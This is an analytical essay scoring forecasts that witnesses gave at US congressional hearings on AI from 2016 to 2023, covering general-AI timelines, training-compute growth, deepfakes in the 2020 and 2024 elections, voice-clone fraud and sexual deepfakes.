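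These results can be reconciled. Workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, and a firm that stops hiring juniors changes nothing for the people it already employs, so a real fall in employment among young workers could barely register in an average. The cause of the fall is less certain. It could also reflect the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 or technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms, which makes those factors less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't rule them out.

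If the effect is real, it differs from the one Congress heard about in 2016. McAfee and Holzer both described technology taking routine work from people in the middle and at the bottom, while those with technical, analytical or creative skills did well. Young software developers had the skills that the witnesses recommended. Students seem to have noticed, as undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). But enrolment reflects what students expect, and their expectations may come from news coverage.

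The labour-market studies also measured the effects of much weaker systems than those on sale now. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Employers take time to reorganise around a new tool, as McAfee and Holzer both told the Joint Economic Committee, so a finding of little disruption in 2025 is weak evidence about later years.

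## 2016 to 2018: general AI and the growth of computing power

Witnesses who discussed self-driving cars and jobs mostly had narrow AI in mind, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Other witnesses told Congress when to expect general AI, which would handle the full range of tasks people can. Those forecasts are harder to score than a carmaker's launch date, because "general" can mean several things and most of the dates were decades away. One witness gave a precise forecast of computing power, which was too high by a factor of more than two thousand.

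### The first hearing on AI, November 2016

A Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" on November 30, 2016. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, describes it as the first hearing Congress had held solely on AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was one of the five witnesses. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* reports that he thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", and that it was more important to work on questions people could answer now.

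Such a forecast is nearly impossible to get wrong. It would fail only if general AI arrived before the end of November 2026 or still had not arrived in 2116. Someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2100 could both have agreed with him.

Brockman's forecast was right about the lower end of its range, which has only just passed. At the end of November 2026, AI still did not meet his test for AGI, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The best agents failed at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The forecast as a whole cannot be scored until the upper end of the range, ninety years from now.

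Statisticians score ranges with a rule that charges for width. If a forecaster is 90% sure that the answer $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the score is

$$S = (u-l) + 20 \times (\text{distance of } x \text{ outside the range})$$

A lower score is better, and the 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss. A range of ten to a hundred years scores 90 if the answer falls inside it. A range of 20 to 40 years scores 20 if it is right, and still beats the wide one if it misses by less than three and a half years. But if general AI took 60 years, the narrow range would score 420. So a wide range can score better than a narrow one, and it is the honest answer from someone who doesn't know. Brockman gave no confidence level, so there is no way to calculate his score. His range also didn't help the subcommittee decide whether to act, because ten years is less than two Senate terms and no senator there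 would live another hundred.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman wrote, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." By "general" he meant systems weaker than AGI that would have a range of capabilities, solve many tasks, and improvise when they ran into trouble. They would also need new kinds of tests, because a fixed set of questions poorly measures a system that acts in the world.

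Both parts of Brockman's prediction came true. A single model can now write a program, translate a letter and describe a photograph, and if the program fails, the model will usually try another approach. Researchers have built tests from real jobs to keep up with these abilities. Brockman gave no date, but the change came within about seven years. His prediction was not obvious in 2016, when the most famous AI system, AlphaGo, could only play the board game Go.

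### Moore and Horvitz

Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former vice president at Google, testified as an academic witness. The Register reports that he compared the AI systems of the day to "idiot savants" that were very good at searching whatever space people defined for them.

Moore (2016) was more hopeful in his written testimony, *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. He wrote that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, created the potential to get from narrow AI to general AI. The word "potential" makes this claim too weak to score. The testimony was still useful because it identified the right technique, since today's general-purpose systems are all built with deep learning.

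Two of his other statements cannot be checked. He said that AI systems "may always have limitations" and would therefore work alongside people, and that AI applications would begin to accelerate rapidly across many industries. The acceleration has happened, but "rapidly" is doubtful, because fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau in autumn 2023 that they were using AI.

Moore also mentioned economists who thought AI might add as much as two percentage points to annual growth by 2035. Brockman similarly claimed that AI could double growth rates by the same year. These were not independent forecasts, since both men drew on the same 2016 report by the consulting firm Accenture. Neither claim can be scored until 2035, and both witnesses hedged.

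Eric Horvitz, a company witness who ran Microsoft's main research lab, warned of hype about general AI and told senators to "reflect and review what's possible", according to The Register. Horvitz (2016) reminded them in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the founders of the field had proposed in 1955 to make a significant advance in a single summer. His own forecasts were about hospitals and roads.

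The best of these predictions came from Horvitz, who cited an estimate that collision warnings combined with assisted and automatic braking could cut serious injuries in rear-end crashes by nearly 50%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later found that cars with such systems had 56% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries than cars without them. The institute counted all injuries, not just serious ones, but the figures are close enough to call the forecast borne out.

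Horvitz also wrote that AI could save many thousands of lives on the roads. About 38,000 people died on American roads in 2016 and about 39,000 in 2024. The technology did roughly what he expected in the cars that had it, but many cars lacked it, and people were also driving more, speeding and looking at their phones.

Horvitz thought that systems for catching errors could save tens of thousands of hospital patients a year. He gave no date, so his prediction can't be checked, and the evidence since then is mixed. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed it in a 2021 test at a Michigan hospital system. A different program did better the next year. Patients whose doctors responded to its alerts within three hours were less likely to die, although doctors who respond quickly may also give better care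 in other ways.

### Etzioni's savants, February 2018

Another subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on machine learning on December 12, 2017, but the printed record, *Digital Decision-Making*, did not come out until 2019. The House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology began a series of AI hearings on February 14, 2018.

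Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a professor at the University of Washington, was one of its witnesses. He counts here as a company witness and a lab leader because his testimony mentions the institute first and the institute builds AI. He is therefore in the same group as Brockman, though his opinions were much closer to Moore's.

Etzioni (2018), in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni*, called superintelligence "over-hyped" and wrote that researchers were building narrow systems. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which could not play poker, cross the street or say anything about the game it had just won. He called such systems "AI savants", much as Moore had.

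He also said they were narrow because people chose the categories, such as cats and dogs, and labelled thousands of examples. An algorithm then did only what he called the last mile of learning, which was to find a statistical pattern that would sort new examples. He expected "more and more of this" in health care, business and elsewhere over the next five or ten years.

Taken literally, that forecast was correct. Hospitals and companies use far more machine learning than they did in 2018, and much of it still sorts things into categories. But a member who relied on the forecast would not have expected the most important development. The systems that made AI famous in 2022 and 2023 learned mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of ordinary text, which nobody has to label because the text itself contains the right answer. This removed the bottleneck Etzioni had described and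 much of the narrowness. His forecast still gets a good verdict because he never said the narrowness would last, although it pointed his audience in the wrong direction.

Etzioni also wrote that no machine had even a modicum of common sense, and that it was one of the hardest things to give them. This was a fair description of AI in 2018. Within two years, a language model scored about 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Researchers had designed the puzzles to require common sense, but some of those researchers then concluded that they were easier to solve without it than they had thought.

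He was plainly right, though, when he told members that it was getting easier for an AI to pretend to be a person and would become easier still. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted with a human and a machine at the same time and guessed which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

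### Two views of general AI, June 2018

Two witnesses at the House Science Committee's hearing of June 26, 2018 disagreed about how soon general AI might arrive. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), defined it as a system at least as intelligent as people and said it was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all", according to the committee's transcript. Brockman spoke next and told members that AGI might be "in reach sooner than commonly expected".

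Persons's forecast can't be confirmed until 2038, since "decades" must mean at least two, but the arrival of general AI before then would prove it wrong. The forecast matched the mainstream view. A White House report of October 2016 and surveys of AI researchers had also put general AI at least decades away.

But the forecast was also firmer in spoken testimony than in writing. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), the full printed record, includes the GAO's written statement, which attributes the view that general AI is decades away only to "some observers" and omits the words "if at all". When Chairwoman Barbara Comstock sent follow-up questions about AGI, the GAO replied that its assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI". The assessment drew on a two-day meeting of 21 experts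 in July 2017. They mostly discussed self-driving cars, criminal justice, finance and cybersecurity, so members heard a passing remark about general AI as if it were a finding.

Brockman's view also differed between his spoken and written testimony, though less. He said OpenAI could not confidently rule out AGI, and wrote that it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction", which is no easier to check. His phrase "sooner than commonly expected" is slightly easier to check, because AGI by about 2040 would probably count, but he gave no date.

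Nineteen months earlier, in 2016, he had told senators that general AI was at least ten years away, which meant 2026 at the earliest. By 2018 he would not rule out its arrival within five years. He seems to have changed his mind because of OpenAI's new figures on computing power.

Congressman Daniel Lipinski asked about the disagreement. Brockman said he didn't know the GAO report well enough to comment, although he had written in his statement that OpenAI took part in a GAO-led study of AI in 2017. He added that the growth in computing power did not mean AGI would happen soon, only that "we're in a fog". Persons replied that many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast it would come. By this point their positions were close. "Unlikely for decades" and "can't rule it out" are both reasonable descriptions of an event with a 10% chance of happening in ten years. Neither man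 gave a probability, so Lipinski could not tell whether they disagreed about the odds or only about wording.

### Nurses, spending and transfer learning

Fei-Fei Li, speaking for AI4ALL, gave no dates for AGI. She had just spent days with her mother in intensive care, where she watched nurses do hundreds of different tasks in a shift. She said it was very hard to imagine machines replacing the entire profession, even on the most optimistic assessment of the technology. She expected AI to take over parts of the job, and gave the example of a voice assistant that would help nurses with their charts.

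She set no deadline, so the first claim can't be checked, but events so far are consistent with it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just under 3 million registered nurses in 2018 and about 3.2 million in 2023. The claim was also safe, since "the entire profession" allows for very large losses. The example about charts was more informative. Software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the notes is now common among doctors, and Microsoft announced a version for nurses in 2025.

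Li's written statement also contained a number with a deadline. She cited a projection by the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) that AI spending would reach $57.6 billion by 2021. IDC's own estimate for that year was about $85 billion, so the forecast was borne out, and was too low by about a third. (The firm may have changed what it counted in between.)

The fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, was absent but submitted a written statement. It has had less attention than Brockman's and in some ways has held up better. Carbonell called general intelligence a "still distant goal" but predicted a resurgence of work on it. He thought this would come more from existing methods combining into larger systems than from a radically new idea, and named transfer learning, networks that configure themselves, more flexible robots and more natural dialogue systems.

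Transfer learning means using what a system learned on one task to help with another. Carbonell compared it to the way a person who can drive a car can also drive a small truck after a few awkward moments. AI systems at the time usually had to learn each new task from scratch. He called transfer learning "a small but important step towards AGI".

Two weeks before the hearing, OpenAI had released an early example, the first GPT, which was the ancestor of ChatGPT. Brockman mentioned it in half a sentence, as a neural network that had learned by reading 7,000 books. It learned from the books to predict text and then needed only a little extra training for each new task. Carbonell's prediction was partly right. Transfer learning and dialogue systems did lead to far more general AI, but self-configuring networks and robots contributed little.

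He made two smaller predictions that came true. He expected companies to bid record prices for AI researchers, and in 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He also expected people who thought AGI impossible to change their criteria once machines could pass for human in conversation. Machines have since passed for human, and the argument has moved on to harder tests.

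### A doubling every three and a half months

Brockman based his case for taking AGI seriously on the growth of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. OpenAI had estimated that training compute for the largest AI systems had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. He told the committee that, with proven hardware alone, "we expect this to continue for the next five years."

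This is an unusually good forecast to score, because it has a quantity, a rate and a deadline of mid-2023. Five years is 60 months, so it implies

$$2^{60/3.5} \approx 2^{17.1} \approx 145{,}000$$

He can be held to this figure even though he never spoke it aloud, because two other statements he made to the committee show that he meant it. He compared the growth in computing power to a phone battery that went from lasting a day to lasting 800 years and then, five years later, 100 million years. The second step is a factor of 125,000, close to 145,000. He later spoke of "about ten orders of magnitude" in all, which is consistent with 300,000 times 145,000, or about $4\times10^{10}$.

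The research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of hundreds of models. By its estimates, AlphaGo Zero, an October 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used the most of any listed model up to mid-2018, and GPT-4 used the most up to mid-2023.

| | Largest run, mid-2018 (operations) | Largest run, mid-2023 (operations) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's forecast | $3.4\times10^{23}$ | $4.9\times10^{28}$ | 145,000-fold |
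| Epoch AI's estimates | $3.4\times10^{23}$ | $2.1\times10^{25}$ | about 62-fold |
| Doubling every 18 months | $3.4\times10^{23}$ | $3.4\times10^{24}$ | about 10-fold |

The forecast was too high by a factor of about 2,300. Compute doubled about six times in those five years, or once every ten months, instead of the seventeen times forecast. Epoch's figures are estimates, since OpenAI has never published how much compute GPT-4 used. But even if GPT-4 used ten times as much as Epoch estimates, the forecast would still be more than 200 times too high.

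The trend stopped almost at once. Epoch estimates that GPT-3, from mid-2020, used slightly less compute than AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At Brockman's rate, compute would have risen more than 100-fold in the two years between the hearing and GPT-3. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, two years past the deadline, was still only about a hundredth of what Brockman had expected by 2023.

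Brockman's forecast was not borne out. He predicted that a particular rate of growth would continue, and it didn't. He was right that the growth would be extraordinary by ordinary standards, since compute grew about six times as much as it would have under the old rule that computers double in power every 18 months. But if any large increase earned partial credit, he could have predicted a million-fold or a billion-fold rise and scored just as well.

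Brockman's written statement was more careful than his spoken testimony and gave a much better forecast. In it, he expected the trend to continue but gave no end date, and wrote that the current approach "allows for substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. As a forecast of actual growth in the largest runs, this was partly right, with big increases from 2021 but almost none before that.

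The weak point in Brockman's forecast was cost, which anyone on the committee could have found with a short calculation. His statement used an 18-month doubling time for ordinary hardware progress, which makes computing about ten times cheaper over five years. A 145,000-fold increase in compute would therefore require about 14,500 times as much spending on each of the largest runs. A run that cost $1 million in 2018 would grow into one that cost $14.5 billion in 2023. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At GPT-4's price per operation, a run of the size Brockman forecast would have cost at least $230 billion.

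Brockman gave a partial answer in his statement, writing that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 startups, most of them American, that were building new AI computers, and that researchers were learning to use many machines at once. But using more machines doesn't make them cheaper. Even if the startups had made computing 100 times cheaper, spending would have had to rise more than a thousandfold. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers had been able to make a one-time jump from a couple of graphics cards to large clusters.

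### Which witness served the committee better?

Brockman's number was badly wrong, but the conclusion he drew from it looks good. He told members that general-purpose systems were advancing faster than most people realised, and ChatGPT appeared four and a half years later. It took far less compute than he had expected, partly because algorithms improved quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Over five years that is a factor of about 180, which multiplied by the 62-fold growth in compute gives about 11,000. This is still well short of 145,000, though much closer than 62, and the eight-month figure is quite uncertain. Brockman had named algorithms as one of the three foundations of AI, but his number was for compute, which by this estimate contributed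 less.

He also recommended that the government measure progress in AI, and was pleased that Congress was considering giving the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute got a centre for testing advanced AI models in late 2023. Such a centre would have been useful five years earlier, whether AGI was ten or fifty years away.

Persons may yet turn out to be right about general AI. Reporting what experts think is a sensible job for a government scientist, and it protects legislators from relying on the most excited witness. He also gave good advice on jobs, saying that nobody really knew how AI would affect employment and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics should collect better data. But the expert opinion he passed on about general AI was thin. Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, pointed out at the hearing that the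 GAO's expert opinions were already a year old. Foster had seen how much difference computing power made, and he told the witnesses it would bring "a huge leap forward" even without new ideas.

For a committee deciding whether to follow general AI, Brockman was probably the better witness, because the harm from being surprised by a technology is much greater than the effort of watching it closely. If a warning would be worth a hundred times the expense of measuring progress, the measurement is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing the warning is above 1%, and nothing Persons said implied a lower chance. His phrasing still made the subject easy to set aside, and Comstock had already said in her opening remarks that AGI was decades away.

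Brockman would have been by far the worse witness for a committee planning something that depended on the actual amount of computing, such as power supplies for data centres or a budget for university researchers. He also had an interest in making the subject seem urgent, as OpenAI needed money and talent, and within a year it had set up a profit-making arm to raise billions. Neither point makes his warning wrong, but members would have done well to heed it without relying on his number, and to ask what the computers would cost.

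## June 2019 and May 2023: faked media and elections

On June 13, 2019, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was one of four witnesses at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic faked video or audio made with AI. His colleague Greg Brockman had given the House Science Committee a forecast of computing power a year earlier, but Clark offered no numbers or dates. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave senators a similar warning. The first hearing was held with the 2020 election in view and the second with the 2024 election in view, so there is now evidence to score both warnings against.

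### The House hearing of June 2019

AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) described experts telling lawmakers how hard it would be to stop deepfakes from interfering in the 2020 election. But in the official transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), most of the talk about 2020 comes from the chairman, Adam Schiff, whose remarks aren't testimony because he was a member of Congress. He imagined a foreign government faking a video of a candidate taking a bribe, and said that 2021 would be too late for social media companies to act.

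Clint Watts was the only witness to attach a specific danger to a date. Watts, who worked for two foreign-policy nonprofits and so counts as an advocate, said he would be "very worried" about a fake video showing voting systems out of order on election day 2020. He gave no probability, so his worry can't be checked as a prediction, but something fairly close happened. Two weeks before the vote, Iranian hackers circulated a video that appeared to show someone breaking into voter registration systems to produce fraudulent ballots. They needed only a screen recording and a false story, not a deepfake. John Ratcliffe, who had sat on the committee in 2019 and was by then director of national intelligence, announced Iran's role within a day or so.

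Watts also forecast that Russia would acquire synthetic media and use it against its adversaries, and that China would probably do the same. Both countries did. In 2020 Facebook removed a Russian operation whose fake journalists had AI-generated faces, and Microsoft reported that a Chinese group had posted faked audio of a politician during Taiwan's election in January 2024. Watts thought China might overtake Russia, but American intelligence officials said in September 2024 that Russia had produced the most AI content about that year's US election.

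The other forecasts were about the technology. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, expected fake media to become easier to make and more convincing, and the problems to get worse. OpenAI had already met the problem with GPT-2, a text-writing model that it feared people would use for propaganda. It was releasing the model in stages, smallest version first, so that it could watch for misuse. (It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of any.)

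David Doermann of the University at Buffalo had run the Pentagon's research programme on detecting doctored media. He testified that it was only a matter of time before the detectors of 2019 became less effective. When Congressman Jim Himes asked whether undetectable deepfakes were one, two, five or ten years away, Doermann explained the difficulties but did not give a number.

Clark and Doermann were both right. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Alyssa Chandra and colleagues tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with results on older test sets, a standard measure of accuracy was about 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. The two men's forecasts were useful but not very daring, since they extended a trend that anyone in the field could see.

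Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, explained the "liar's dividend", a term she had coined with Bobby Chesney. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. She expected wrongdoers to try this, and they have. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated.

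*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports experiments with more than 15,000 American adults that tested whether the trick works. Participants read about or watched real political scandals, and some were then shown the politician's claim that the story was false. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen it on video. Citron's forecast about behaviour came true. Her broader fear, that people would stop trusting genuine video, had not come true in these experiments, which mostly predate the best fakes.

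Jeffrey Westling of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, was not on the panel but submitted a dissenting statement to the committee for the record. Westling (2019), in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes*, compared deepfakes with Photoshop, which had also led people to predict the death of truth. He expected society to adapt without broad legislation. He also doubted that people would believe deepfakes more readily than cruder fakes, because belief depends mainly on who shares a story and whether it fits what the reader already thinks.

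### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on May 16, 2023 by playing a fake recording of himself. Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had generated the audio, and ChatGPT had written the script. He then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

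Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that he was nervous and that one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the following year, was the models' ability to persuade people through "one-on-one" interactive disinformation. Like Westling, he made a comparison with Photoshop, which fooled people for a while until they learned to be suspicious, and he said AI would be like that "but on steroids". None of these statements is a prediction about what would happen in 2024, so they can't be checked.

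Gary Marcus, the retired New York University professor, said more bluntly that outsiders would use the new systems to affect American elections, and that the systems would create persuasive lies on a scale never seen before. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, called misinformation a hugely important problem and wanted companies to disclose how any algorithm used in elections had performed, but she made no forecast about 2024.

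At the hearing, Marcus also cited a study in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found about 50 sites written by bots. He predicted "much, much more of that". NewsGuard's count reached 1,271 by May 2025, so he was right. He also said precisely targeted advertising based on AI was definitely coming. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose their advertisements. When asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertising, Altman said he "wouldn't say never", which no outcome could contradict. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

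Altman's statement about GPT-5 got the most attention. Hawley asked about an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Strictly speaking, this describes an intention, so it would have been true even if OpenAI had changed its mind in June.

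The forecast, which ran to November 16, 2023, appears to have come true. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had "recently begun" training its next frontier model, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the forecast was a safe one about the company's own plans, like GM's date for Super Cruise. The answer also made a pause sound less urgent, since the best-known laboratory seemed to have paused already.

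### What happened in 2020 and 2024

People who warn about AI and elections often don't distinguish between the claims that convincing fakes are possible, that people will use them widely, and that they will change who wins.

| Claim | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People could make convincing fakes | Yes, with some skill | Yes, cheaply and within minutes |
| They widely used fakes to deceive voters | No | Some did, but fakes were a small part of known misinformation |
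| Fakes changed the result | No evidence | No evidence, though a small effect would be hard to see |

The best test of fakes from the 2020 campaign supports both Clark and Westling. For *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media* (2021), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger hired an actor and made deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals. From a sample of more than 5,000 Americans, they showed some people the videos and gave others the same scandals as audio or text. They reported that the videos fooled nearly half of the people who saw them, and that the audio and text versions fooled about the same share.

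That may be why so few people used deepfakes in 2020. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked false claims about that vote, logged 639 cases in *The Long Fuse* (2021). About 72% involved attempts to make the election look illegitimate, and the most successful stories generally attached a false explanation to a real event or real footage. The viral deepfakes Schiff described did not disrupt the 2020 election, although many other false claims did.

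By 2024 the tools were much better, and people did use them. In January a political consultant paid a magician $150 to clone President Biden's voice, then sent out a recorded call telling New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November. State officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. In August OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian group was using to write articles and comments about the presidential candidates. Most of the articles and comments got few or no likes or shares.

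*Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) found that a Russian-linked website published more than twice as many articles a day after it began using OpenAI's models in 2023. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Marcus's forecast that outsiders would use AI to affect elections came true, if "affect" means "try to influence".

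Counts of fakes from 2024 are low, however:

- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database of election deepfakes from around the world that the magazine Wired had compiled. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were satire, and some came from campaigns translating their own candidate's speeches. For the deceptive ones, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, and it was usually modest.
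- Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute looked for AI fakes that went viral. They found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.
- Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

All three methods depend on somebody noticing the fake, and Meta had reason to report a low number. But the methods are quite different, and all indicate that AI was a minor source of deception. American intelligence officials reached a similar conclusion in September 2024, when they called AI an accelerant of foreign influence but not yet a revolutionary tool. Clark had also called AI an "accelerant" in 2019.

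It is harder to say whether the fakes changed any votes. In New Hampshire they can't have changed the winner, because Biden beat his nearest rival by more than 50,000 votes, at least twice the number of calls. The presidential election was closer. Harris lost Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by a total of about 230,000 votes out of 16 million. She would have won the presidency if about 115,000 voters in those states, or 0.7%, had switched from Trump to her in the right places. No poll could detect a shift that small, let alone trace it to a fake recording.

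There is no evidence that fakes decided the election, but the available methods would probably have missed a decisive effect. The same is true of Slovakia's September 2023 election, which people most often cite as one swung by a fake. Two days before the vote, a faked recording of a liberal party leader discussing vote-rigging appeared, and his party lost by about five points. Polls had been moving for other reasons, and nobody measured who had heard the recording.

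Experiments support Altman's concern about one-on-one persuasion better than the 2024 campaign does. Before the election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans each talk to a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the typical effect of a political advertisement. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. However, the participants had agreed to argue about politics with a chatbot, which most voters don't do. There is no good evidence that any campaign used chatbots this way on a large scale in 2024.

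Chatbots can also mislead voters by accident. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that when she asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a Minnesota polling place, the tweet sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. The problem remained in October 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test that month in which seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of questions about how to vote, and ChatGPT was wrong about one time in ten.

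### Precautions and missed fakes

People who gave the warnings have two reasonable replies to the low counts. One is that precautions worked. In the month before the 2024 election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and Meta's AI refused 590,000, according to the companies. The other is that researchers miss most fakes, especially convincing ones and those spread by phone or private message.

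The refusals show demand for pictures of politicians, but many of those requests were surely jokes. Free image generators with no such filter had been available since 2022, and from August 2024 xAI's Grok would draw the candidates in almost any situation. If filters were the main limit on deceptive fakes, these tools should have produced a great many, and the known cases don't suggest that they did. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, that anyone who wants to mislead voters can already do it cheaply, seems more likely.

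State laws offer a cleaner test of whether precautions work. Texas and California restricted political deepfakes within months of the 2019 hearing, and about 20 states had done so by the 2024 election. Researchers could count deceptive fakes about state candidates before and after each law took effect, and compare the change with that in states without such a law. If precautions work, the number should fall, or at least rise more slowly, in the states with laws.

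For missed fakes, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams search separately for fakes from the same election. If the first finds $n_1$, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 40 fakes and the other finds 30. If 20 are on both lists, there were probably about 60 fakes, and the teams caught most of them. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimate is 400, and the teams' low counts are very weak evidence that fakes were rare. The method assumes that every fake is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would tend to find the viral ones, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

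The effect on votes is also easier to measure in a small case than in a national one. Phone companies keep call records, and New Hampshire records who voted. A researcher with access to both could compare turnout among Democrats who got the fake Biden call with turnout among similar Democrats who didn't. With 10,000 people in each group and turnout around 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points. If the call had kept 2% of recipients at home, the researcher could probably detect it.

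Until someone does work like this, the replies remain possible but unproven. They matter less to the witnesses' scores than they otherwise would, because no witness at either hearing clearly forecast that fakes would change an election result. Such a forecast might have been impossible to check anyway, because so many people acted on the warnings.

### Fraud

The witnesses said much less about fraud, and what they said has proved more accurate. Clark mentioned criminals using AI voices in telephone scams and suggested making it harder to fake a caller's number. In 2023 Marcus told senators that criminals were going to create "counterfeit people".

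The first well-known case happened in March 2019, before Clark testified, but was not reported until August. Fraudsters imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to send them €220,000. Marcus's forecast came true within a year. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after joining a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

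Voice clones can fool even careful listeners. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played pairs of recordings to listeners, who thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real or artificial, listeners identified the clones only about 60% of the time.

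Criminals did what Marcus predicted, but the total cost is much less certain. In its annual report on internet crime, the FBI put losses for 2024 at $16.6 billion, a third more than the year before. It did not separate the cases that involved AI, so those figures don't show whether AI caused much of the increase.

Citron had warned that a fake video of a chief executive, released the night before a company sold shares to the public, could ruin the sale. No such case is known, but the prediction can't be checked because Citron said only that this could happen. Six days after Marcus warned senators about market manipulation, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter and pushed the S&P 500 share index down by about 0.3% before it recovered within minutes.

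### Sexual imagery

Citron's best forecast was that sexual deepfakes would increasingly harm women and minorities, perhaps for years, because victims had few ways to get a video taken down. She told the House Intelligence Committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose critics had put her face into a pornographic video in 2018 and circulated it with her home address. Ayyub withdrew from the internet for months.

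The forecast came true, at least for women. In September 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and the ones on dedicated pornography sites all showed women. A researcher who tracked the 35 largest sites for Wired found about 113,000 uploads in the first nine months of 2023. The growth is far too large to be explained by differences between the two counts, which covered different sites.

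Surveys measure the harm more directly. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), and 2.2% said someone had made or shared such an image of them, or threatened to. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-safety group Thorn, about one in 17 said they had been victims of deepfake nudes.

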